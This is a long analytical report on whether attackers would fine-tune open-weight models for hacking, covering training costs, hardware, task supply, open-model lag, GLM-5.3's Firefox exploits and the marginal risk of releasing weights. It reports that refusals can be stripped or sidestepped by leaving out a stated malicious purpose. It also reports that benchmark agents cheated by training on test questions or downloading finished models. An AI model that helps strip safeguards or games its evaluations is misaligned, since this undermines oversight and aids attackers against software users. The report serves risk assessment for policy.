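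The computing power used for security training is hard to separate from the rest, because the companies spent most of it on other tasks. Each step of Xiaomi's main run used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so the 30 steps in its published timeline come to about 750,000 attempts. If 4% of those were on security, that would be around 30,000 attempts and, at the average cost per attempt, roughly $100,000 of the $2.6 million spent on Pro. The true figure could be quite different, since some kinds of task produced up to 90 times as much text as others.

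An outsider could match several of these advantages. The archive of known flaws is public, and Xiaomi has published its training software and about 1,000 security tasks with their checks. *Mastermind* (2026), an academic paper, trained a planning model on similar material (260 CyberGym tasks) through Tinker, a commercial service that runs training for its customers. The $0.9 million Xiaomi spent on Flash is also within the budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined.

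An outsider who downloads GLM-5.3 gets the results of its long and varied general training, which would be the hardest part to reproduce. The remaining difficulty is finding something useful to teach it. GLM-5.3 is already close to the practical ceiling on triggering known flaws, the skill with the most public training tasks. It could improve much more at building complete attacks, but Xiaomi's published security tasks do not cover that skill, and no public archive of attacks is nearly as large as OSS-Fuzz.

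## How much compute, data and skill would an attacker need?

Published reinforcement-learning runs on language models have cost between $76 and $2.6 million in computing. Almost anyone could afford the cheapest runs, and an attacker working at that scale is more likely to be short of tasks whose results can be checked reliably, or of the expertise to write them, than of money. Xiaomi's training of MiMo-V2.6-Pro is at the expensive end, and repeating it would take millions of dollars, a large cluster of processors and a team that can keep the cluster running.

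### Estimating the cost of a run

A trainer pays first for the text the model generates while it attempts tasks. That cost is a simple product:

generation cost = tasks × attempts per task × passes × tokens per attempt × price per token

Suppose a trainer has 1,000 coding tasks that a program can check. The model makes five passes through the whole set, with 16 attempts at each task per pass, for a total of 80,000 attempts. The table gives their cost for two attempt lengths and two prices.

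| Tokens per attempt | Total tokens | At $0.50 per million tokens | At $15 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 4 billion | $2,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 million | 80 billion | $40,000 | $1.2 million |

The lower price is an assumption for a small model, and the higher one is close to what the largest open-weight models cost now. AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* (2026), an index of prices and scores, listed Kimi K3 at $18 in August 2026, apparently the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes $15.

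Xiaomi's spending gives a similar figure. The 30 steps in the *MiMo-V2.6* timeline used roughly 81 to 111 billion tokens, and generation accounted for 43.8% of the $2.6 million spent on the Pro model. If those steps were the whole run, Xiaomi paid $10 to $14 per million tokens generated.

Smaller models are cheaper to run. Most of the largest open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token. MiMo-V2.6-Pro uses 42 billion of its trillion parameters, and the Flash version uses 15 billion. Pro therefore does 2.8 times as much computation per token, and its training cost 2.9 times as much. If cost stays proportional to the number of parameters used per token, generating a million tokens with a four-billion-parameter model would cost about $1.10, roughly twice the assumed price of $0.50. Although this is a long extrapolation, it suggests that the assumed price is optimistic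 but not absurd.

The length of an attempt depends on the task. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which trained two models to reason in Cantonese, the larger model averaged about 3,700 tokens per attempt. Xiaomi's attempts, many of them long coding jobs, averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Mechanize expects attempts to reach half a million tokens soon, because transcripts have been getting about five times longer each year. With 64 attempts per task, it estimates that each run needs $480 of computing per task. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in showing that bad tasks waste a lot of their buyers' money.

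The estimate also assumes that most groups of attempts teach the model something. At a starting success rate of 1 in 100, most groups contain only failures, so getting the same number of useful groups would take about five and a half times as many attempts as at 1 in 10.

### Checks, updates and failed runs

Running the checks can take almost no compute. In the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, computing the rewards for 150 training steps took about 11 seconds. Xiaomi's AI graders, by contrast, used about an eighth of the company's budget for Pro. A check that starts a fresh copy of a computer system for every attempt probably falls between the two.

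Updating the weights is a larger expense, but its share varies. It accounted for 43.5% of Xiaomi's spending on Pro, almost as much as generation. In the main stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took 81% of each step for the smaller model and 87% for the larger, leaving less than a fifth for everything else. Based on these shares, a full run would cost roughly 1.2 to 2.3 times as much as generation alone. The $2,000 run would then cost $2,400 to $4,600, and the $60,000 run roughly $70,000 to $140,000.

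Some runs also fail. *CantoneseLLM v2* used 1,697 GPU-hours on successful reinforcement learning and another 775, or 46% more, on failed attempts. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains AI models.) *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study that trained models to bargain, needed at most 192 GPU-hours for each final run but about 3,000 for all its training, nearly 16 times as many. An attacker could skip the scientific comparisons included in that total, but not the debugging.

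### What published runs have cost

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) put the cost of renting an H100 GPU at $2.50 to $3 an hour. That price gives a rough dollar cost for studies that report only GPU-hours, although some used other chips.

The cheapest runs trained agents for narrow tasks. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) reports spending $76 to train an agent that browses websites and $108 to train one that does household chores in a text simulation, not counting discarded runs. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports training an eight-billion-parameter agent on four processors in about three days. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that training a 70-billion-parameter model would cost $9,600 at a discounted rental price. That estimate assumes 45 seconds per step on 64 processors, which is optimistic for long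 attempts, because training the 30-billion-parameter model in *CantoneseLLM v2* took 889 seconds per step on about 16 processors.

Reinforcement learning on much larger models has cost around a million dollars or more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the first reinforcement-learning phase of DeepSeek-R1 cost about $1 million, according to Miststack's *RL Environments*.

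| Model | Source | Computing cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents for web browsing and simulated chores | *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* | $76 and $108 | One run each |
| Agent, 8 billion parameters | *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* | About $720 to $860 | One run |
| Cantonese models, 8 and 30 billion | *CantoneseLLM v2* | About $6,200 to $7,400 | Both models, with failed attempts |
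| General model, 70 billion | *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | $9,600 | A worked estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | Miststack | About $1 million | An outside estimate |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, 310 billion | *MiMo-V2.6* | $0.9 million | All reinforcement learning |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 1.02 trillion | *MiMo-V2.6* | $2.6 million | All reinforcement learning |

Almost all these figures leave out salaries. According to Miststack, Nathan Lambert, the lead author of *Tulu 3*, estimates that the project cost over $1 million, even though it bought no data from human contributors. Lambert (2026) said in a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, that complete training of this kind at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires. This trend matters less to an attacker who wants one skill than to a rival laboratory, because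 the attacker does not need the complete process.

### How quickly costs are falling

Epoch AI's Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline, five- to tenfold a year. If training costs fell at the same rates, the $60,000 of generation in the example would cost between $4,600 and $12,000 a year later.

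An attacker would probably save less than that. Roodman and Bye find that the price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that companies briefly charge a premium before competition lowers the price. An attacker who rents processors to run their own copy of a model never pays that premium, so they save nothing when it disappears. Benchmark prices also leave out the cost of updating weights, building tasks and repeating failed runs.

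The cost of training the newest open-weight models may not fall, because the models are getting larger and their attempts longer. Falling costs mainly help an attacker who wants last year's level of skill, which can still be high. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

### Hardware for small and large models

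Training requires enough memory as well as enough money. Each parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, a common format. Training also stores a gradient for each parameter and the running records that the optimizer, the software that adjusts the parameters, uses to decide how far to move each one. With a standard optimizer, the total is about 16 bytes per parameter. The table gives the fewest 80-gigabyte H100s that could hold each model.

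| Parameters | Memory for the weights | H100s for the weights alone | H100s for full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 gigabytes | 1 | 2 |
| 70 billion | 140 gigabytes | 2 | 14 |
| 310 billion | 620 gigabytes | 8 | 62 |
| 1.02 trillion | 2 terabytes | 26 | 204 |

Real runs need more than these minimums, which leave out the memory for attempts in progress and for a second copy of the model that generates attempts while the first one trains. Developers can save memory by storing numbers less precisely or by moving the optimizer's records to ordinary computer memory. Xiaomi did both and still used thousands of processors to process 25,000 attempts per step.

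The chips also have to be closely linked. When a model is too big for one chip, each chip holds a piece of it and has to exchange results with the others for every token. Chips linked over an ordinary internet connection would spend nearly all their time waiting for those results, so gaming computers in different homes are a poor substitute for a data centre.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply. An attacker could rent chips instead, but 204 H100s would cost $12,000 to $15,000 a day at the usual rates, if a provider had that many linked chips available.

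Parameter-efficient training reduces the memory requirement by freezing the original weights and training small additions to them. The best-known method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains two thin strips of numbers and adds their product to a large grid of weights. A 6,144-by-6,144 grid, which matches the width of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's layers, has about 37.7 million numbers. Two strips, each 16 numbers wide and 6,144 long, have about 197,000 in total, or half a per cent as many. The trainer needs gradients and optimizer records only for the strips, so the hardware requirement falls most of the way from the last column of the table to the one before it.

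LoRA also removes the need for a separate reference copy of the model, because switching off the added weights restores the original. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, this saves half the memory. But the frozen weights still have to fit in memory, and generating attempts takes about as much compute as before. Those requirements remain an obstacle for a trillion-parameter model, but with LoRA an attacker could train a 70-billion-parameter model on one rented machine.

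### The shortage of sound tasks

For a small model, good tasks can cost far more than the computing. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. Several put the typical price at $200 to $2,000 per task. At those prices, 1,000 tasks would cost $200,000 to $2 million, at least 100 times the $2,000 spent on generation in the cheapest version of the example.

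For large developers, computing and task costs are more evenly balanced. Mechanize assumes that a developer uses each task in about five runs, which brings the computing cost to $2,400 per task. At that level of spending, a developer can easily justify paying $1,000 for a good task.

The price reflects the work needed to make sure a task is graded reliably. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to protect a grader against reward hacking. Xiaomi had an agent attempt each coding task four times. Another agent looked for correct solutions that the tests had rejected and wrong ones they had accepted. For tasks with a known solution, Xiaomi also reran the tests eight times to catch inconsistent results. A separate agent then tried to cheat, and Xiaomi repaired the tasks until that agent could no longer succeed.

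Tasks must also be neither too hard nor too easy for the model. Interviewees wanted it to succeed on at least 2% or 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. One said that a trainer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A useful collection therefore contains tasks of varied difficulty, rather than many copies of the same one, and needs harder tasks as the model improves.

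An attacker can avoid some of this expense by using published training tasks. Xiaomi has released about 7,000 tasks with checks, including around 3,000 in software engineering, 2,000 in web development and 1,000 in office work. The rest are security tasks, and the OSS-Fuzz archive has many more of the same kind. There is therefore already more free material than a small training run needs for ordinary programming and for triggering known flaws.

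Public collections for complete intrusions are much smaller, and most exist to test models. Building more would mean simulating whole networks. Commercial prices for simulated websites give some idea of the cost. A simple replica costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack costs around $300,000. Public archives contain no comparable supply of reliable ways to check whether fraud or laboratory work has succeeded.

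AI may ease the shortage by generating training tasks. Xiaomi's agents produced coding tasks from existing programs without needing a bug report or a human-written fix. However, one researcher told Barber and Denain that developers often use AI to produce website copies too buggy to be useful for training. An attacker who generated thousands of tasks would still have to find out which ones were usable.

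### Engineering and domain expertise

An attacker needs some machine-learning engineering skill to run the training, and some domain expertise to decide what the model should learn and check whether it has learned it.

The engineering is manageable on one machine, since training software is public and university groups run it routinely. Large runs are much harder. Xiaomi's training stopped because of memory errors in the processors, a failure in the system that managed its computers, and a grader that became unreachable over the network. One group of processors received more than 30 times the average load and ran out of memory. Within 20 steps of a test run, the part of the model that distributes work among its components had drifted so far that 22% of them were nearly idle. Published software doesn't prevent all such failures, and someone has to recognize each one while the attacker pays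 for rented processors.

A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that domain expertise and experience with prompting models matter more than machine-learning skill for writing training tasks. In security, for example, an expert can tell a real break-in from one that only appears to succeed because of the test setup. The $1,500 experiment against Microsoft Defender also took three months of a professional attacker's time, and more computing power would not have replaced that person's expertise.

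### Can AI agents supply the skill?

AI agents can now run a small training project by themselves. Rank and colleagues gave agents a base model of up to four billion parameters, one H100 GPU and ten hours. Each agent had to raise the model's score on one benchmark, with no starter code or training data. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2%, up from 7.5% for the base models. The developers' own finished versions scored 51.1%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the base models' score to 18.1% without any training, and most agents did no better than that.

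The agents did better on some narrow targets. One trained a small Gemma model to call software functions correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The comparison favors the agent's model because Google trained its version for general use, but an attacker would also want a specialized model. Processor rental cost at most about $30 per attempt. In the run that Rank and colleagues describe step by step, the agent also spent $4.62 on model access and adjusted its plan when a training job ran out of time. However, the agent trained the model by imitation, so the run is not evidence that agents can manage reinforcement learning.

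Those results date from March 2026, and agents have improved since. By August, AnotherWrapper listed Kimi K3 at 36.6% on the same benchmark, well above the best result in the original study. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 scored 10.3%. Kimi K3 has open weights, so an attacker could run it without a provider monitoring its use and remove its refusals before asking it for help.

Agents can also use expertise that people have written down. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, argue that an agent training a model has to plan experiments, prepare data and keep track of results for hours, as well as write code. They packaged experienced trainers' habits as fixed workflows and rules, which raised the average score of an agent using the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash from 12.13 to 19.58. Once one person has written such a package, others can use it. *Athanor* (2026) goes further with an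 open system in which frontier agents diagnose a model's weaknesses and run long series of training experiments.

Early evidence suggests that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development (Owen, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). This is only slightly reassuring, because an attacker who follows a published method needs far less originality than a researcher. Small training runs probably no longer require a machine-learning specialist, though no study has tested this with novices.

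Agents are less dependable substitutes for a domain expert. In Rank and colleagues' tests, some agents trained their models on the test questions, and others downloaded an already trained model instead of training their own. An attacker who couldn't spot this cheating might pay for a model that had learned nothing. Agents also write unreliable checks. Rajan found that their repair tests mostly rejected the correct fix.

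### Which input runs short for whom?

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups. Ordinary users run models without changing them, and skilled developers modify them with public tools on one machine. Professional teams can retrain a whole model. Well-resourced actors have money, private data and computing comparable to a model developer's. Tse and colleagues think the risk from modifying the largest models comes mostly from well-resourced actors, because even running these models takes substantial computing and expertise.

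Most attackers may not have to train anything, because they can copy a model that someone else has trained. Tse and colleagues stress that a capable team can release a modified model for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues point out that this has already happened with image generators, and that modified open-weight versions have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also count thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Specialist models may spread less freely, because a group that had paid for a valuable hacking skill might prefer to keep it secret or sell it.

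The table compares the compute, data and skill that four kinds of attacker could bring, assuming none of them has a model that someone else has already trained for the task. "Small" means up to about ten billion parameters, and "frontier-size" means hundreds of billions or more. The table also assumes that a program can check the skill well, as it can for exploiting known software flaws. For fraud or biology, the lack of a sound check would hold back all four attackers.

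| Actor | Small model | Frontier-size model | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | Feasible for a specialist. Evidence: one professional did it for about $1,500. Judgement: harder for a novice, even with AI agents | Light changes on a rented machine at most. Judgement | Expertise for a small model, computing for a large one |
| Criminal group | Feasible. Judgement, based on the low cost of published runs | A short, narrow run is possible, but a long one is unlikely. Judgement | Experienced engineers and varied tasks |
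| Well-funded group | Easy. Evidence on cost: most academic runs cost under $10,000 | Feasible with a strong team. Evidence on cost: Xiaomi spent $0.9 million and $2.6 million, and OpenAI's imagined attacker had at least $1 million. Judgement: a hostile group could hire the engineers | Sound tasks for skills that public archives do not cover |
| State | Easy. Judgement | Feasible, with private tasks and its own security experts. Judgement | Realistic copies of defended targets |

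## Would attackers train a model or use one as released?

Most attackers would probably gain more by downloading the best released model than by training their own. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no extra training. An attacker can also remove a model's refusals, give it a better scaffold, or buy stolen access to a closed model, so custom training is worth the effort only where it beats all of these options.

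### How long an attacker would have to wait

An attacker who wants a more capable hacking model can train one or wait for a developer to publish one. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones gives a rough idea of the wait. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two leading open-weight models did about as well on security tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

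AISI used 70 short tasks and a smaller number of simulated networks. The tasks ranged in difficulty from suitable for a technically minded beginner to normally requiring ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. The main network test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. The results don't show whether it lacked the security skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long plan. Extra security training would help more if the problem was a lack of skill.

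The US CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag for the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months.

| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
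| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

The headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't among the best hacking models even at release.

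Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened since July, because its index measures different things. Most of the index's roughly fifteen benchmarks test how well a model can construct attacks. Closed models also improved sharply in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. That model scored about seven months ahead of the index's trend. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match that jump.

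These comparisons probably overstate the gap from an attacker's point of view. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to measure their full ability, but an ordinary customer can't do that. An attacker with a normal account may therefore get less help from a closed model than its score suggests, but can use the full ability of an open model they run themselves.

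Waiting for a better model also takes no work, and the wait can be short. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and published the weights of GLM-5.3 about two and a half months later. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into attacks. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 in October and found a similar improvement in its ability to develop attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. An attacker who started training GLM-5.2 in June would have had to more than double its score by the end of August to match GLM-5.3, which was free.

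### The cost of running an open model

General open-weight models are already cheap to run, which weakens one of the main attractions of a small specialist model. AISI estimated the cost of its tests from the developers' advertised prices. The per-task figures cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Models compared | Full attempt at the simulated network | One short task |
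|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) likewise reports that GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. An attacker could make about 70 attempts at the network with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts help little if the model stalls at the same step every time.

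### What GLM-5.3 can do as released

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had offered only to selected defenders because of the model's hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 can also build complete attacks on its own.

The results behind that conclusion are close. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In a second test, with 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none.

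Anthropic interprets the rise from zero as crossing a threshold, but four successes are weak evidence for that. If each model had one attempt per task, a model with a true success rate of 2% would score zero about 13% of the time. The improvement on ExploitBench is more convincing.

Anthropic also had a researcher run GLM-5.3 against a copy of a popular browser for a day. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

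Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in a finding that an open rival is less safe. However, others have confirmed the model's ability. In an assessment published twelve days earlier, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

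GLM-5.3 is still well behind the best closed models. Baptista and Chen report that in Z.ai's own tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. On the timed ExploitGym test, Mythos 5 completed 181 tasks in two hours and 247 in six, while GLM-5.3 completed 105 and 130. Anthropic allows only vetted organizations to use Mythos 5.

### Six Firefox releases, but not Chrome

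The Firefox test measured what GLM-5.3 could do to software that people were using at the time. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. Until then, anyone can read a fix and work out which flaw it repairs. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to do this for each of the six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, using only information that was public when each version came out.

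GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six. Each time, it produced a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The model diagnosed its own crashes and dropped approaches that weren't working, both of which gpt-oss-120b had often failed to do a year earlier.

The $1,000 price covers only the computing for one successful attack after the researchers had finished their preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including experiments and building a realistic offline test environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six releases. Ament and colleagues designed the test to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, but such an attacker would struggle to pay for or carry out the preparation.

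The six successes also weren't independent. The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same unpublished second flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release, and they expect similar attacks to be harder from now on. GLM-5.3 might therefore succeed against fewer of the next six releases.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on computing. GLM-5.3 did build complete attacks on some of the flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that ExploitBench uses, but ExploitBench gives the model an old version of the engine alone, with a known flaw in it. An attack on Chrome itself has to work on the current version and get past the browser's other protections. Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might still succeed.

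Attackers would have had little reason to train GLM-5.3 with reinforcement learning to attack either Firefox or Chrome. The released model could already attack Firefox reliably, so training could only have made those attacks faster or cheaper. It never fully succeeded against Chrome, so training would have had no complete success to reward. Training helps attackers most when a released model succeeds occasionally and each failure has serious consequences for the attacker.

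### Refusals, scaffolds and stolen access

Removing a model's refusals costs little and may not be necessary. Vonk puts the price of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Ament and colleagues didn't need to strip them. They described their work as a security exercise, and no company that hosts the model, including Z.ai, refused their requests or blocked them.

CAISI saw the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose but never refused during ten long exploit-building tasks. Refusals that depend on how a request is worded don't stop an attacker who leaves out the purpose.

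A better scaffold can improve a model's performance almost as much as training, as Tencent's multi-agent system did for GLM-5.1. Much of what Epoch AI paid for in the Firefox project was similar preparation. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and says its results probably understate their abilities slightly. When a new model appears, an attacker can reuse a scaffold, or a set of training tasks and checks, but has to run the training again.

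Stolen or resold access lets an attacker use a closed model in someone else's name. That model could be better than any open one, since Mythos 5 completed nearly twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3 in six hours. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register for their strongest hacking models, and such access should get around that requirement. But the provider can still monitor the account and shut it down, and the model's safeguards stay on unless the stolen account belongs to a vetted organization.

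| Option | What the attacker gains | Known cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | Broad hacking ability | About $1,000 per Firefox attack, after preparation | Fails on the hardest targets |
| Refusal removal | Willingness to help | About $1,200 for GLM-5.3 | Adds no skill |
| Better scaffold | More success from the same weights | Varies widely | Takes expertise to build |
| Stolen or resold access | The best closed models | Not publicly known | The provider can detect and block it |
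| Custom training | A narrow skill | $76 to $2.6 million in published runs | Needs good tasks and a sound check, and dates quickly |

### What attackers are doing

Most of the attacks that investigators have described involve existing models. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to AI models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

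This is close to what the NCSC had expected. In an earlier forecast, it judged that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and that systems without the latest security fixes would therefore suffer more attacks. Attackers don't need a specialist model to exploit known flaws if a general one can already read a published fix and build an attack from it.

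Anthropic has documented two campaigns in which attackers used its Claude model to carry out much of an intrusion, one of them for espionage. Saxe cites both in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* as early examples of what criminals could do with a private open-weight model. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that criminals would gain most from an agent that helps with many tasks. If so, a model trained to excel at one task would be of limited use to them. They have to break in, stay hidden, move through the network and turn the access into money, and a general model can help with all of these.

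Serious attacks with the newest open models have been hard to document. On 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3*. But victims can take longer than a month to discover a break-in, and longer still to work out how it happened. The rise that the British agency reported began at about the time the weights came out. That timing doesn't show that GLM-5.3 caused it, because other open models and resold access were also available.

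These cases show that attackers use models, but not whether any have trained one with reinforcement learning. Such training would be hard to detect because it runs on the attacker's own or rented machines, where it looks like any other training job. Victims see the attack but not the model's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor their own services, but this gives them little information about open-weight models running elsewhere. To confirm such training, investigators would probably need to seize a server, find a leaked model or catch someone selling one.

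A lack of reports would therefore prove less if investigators rarely noticed such training. If 20 groups had each trained a specialist model and investigators had a 5% chance of discovering each one, the chance that they would discover none would be 0.95^20, or 36%. With a 50% chance for each, it would be about one in a million. The true chance of discovery is unknown, but it is probably low for training.

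A lack of reports would be weak evidence that no group is using a specialized model sparingly, but better evidence that such models haven't caused widespread damage. If one had, using methods that general models can't manage, security companies would probably notice the damage and look for an explanation.

### Where custom training could still pay

Whether training saves money depends on how often the attacker will use the result:

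successes needed to break even = training cost / saving per success

GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each. A training run on a model of that size might cost $100,000, within the range estimated earlier for 1,000 short coding tasks. Even if training made every later attack free, the attacker would need 100 of them to recover the money. Mozilla now updates Firefox every week, so an attacker who developed a new attack for every release would need nearly two years to do so. Much better free models would almost certainly appear before then.

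Training looks more worthwhile for a small model with a low starting success rate. In the Microsoft Defender experiment, Avery's specialist succeeded in about 8% of attempts, and the best general models in about 1%. If each attempt costs $1, a success costs $100 with the general model and $12.50 with the specialist, so the $1,500 spent on computing is recovered after 18 successes. Adding three months of an expert's time, if that is worth $30,000, raises the number to 360. An attacker who attacks the same kind of target every day might reach that figure, provided the defender doesn't update its product first.

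Failed attempts on a live system can alert the defender, so a higher success rate on the first try is worth more than the formula suggests. This is the strongest argument for training a model against one kind of target that many organizations use, since the attacker can practise on a copy and then needs few attempts on each victim.

A small private model could also suit attackers who want to avoid hosting companies. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Its weights take up 320 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so running it comfortably would take something like eight H100s, which rent for roughly $480 to $580 a day. The provider also has a record of the customer. With a small specialist like the Linux privilege-escalation model, attackers avoid the rent and the customer record, but they get a much narrower range of skills.

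Training could matter most for a skill that released models lack. Developers train models to find and exploit flaws partly because defenders need the same skills. They have much less reason to train a model to evade antivirus products, which may be why the general models did badly in Avery's 2025 comparison. Current models may do better without further training.

Models lack some skills because developers removed the relevant training material, as OpenAI did with some of gpt-oss's biology data. Reinforcement learning alone is a poor way to restore such a skill, because the model may have no successes to learn from. The attacker would first need examples for the model to imitate, from experts or from another model that still has the skill.

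## How does automatic checking change the marginal risk of releasing weights?

Automatic checks make almost every open-weight model more useful to attackers, including models published long ago. A new release therefore usually adds less risk than its improvement from training would suggest, because attackers could have trained an older model instead. The main exception is a new model that sometimes succeeds at a task where older models almost always fail, because training can then improve the new model but not the older ones. Even when a release adds little risk, training increases the total risk and makes it arrive sooner.

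### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do by other means. Absolute risk is the total risk from a model's abilities, whatever else is available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that the debate over open models should focus on marginal risk. For example, an open model that can describe a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same description is on Wikipedia.

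An analyst using Kapoor and colleagues' framework first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst next looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

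They also worked through two cases. In early 2024 they judged that using open models to automate the search for software flaws added little risk. Attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and no malicious users were known to have succeeded with an open model. They judged that open image models added considerable risk of sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune one to depict a particular person and share it with people who had no technical skill. Making these images required no automatic verifier, since a person can judge a picture at a glance.

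The conclusion about software flaws is now out of date, but its assumptions are still useful. They were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

Analysts can also use Kapoor and colleagues' framework to compare a release with a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model only through a monitored service. The researchers warn against assuming that such a service is safe, because its safeguards can fail too. They say the framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

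### What a new release adds

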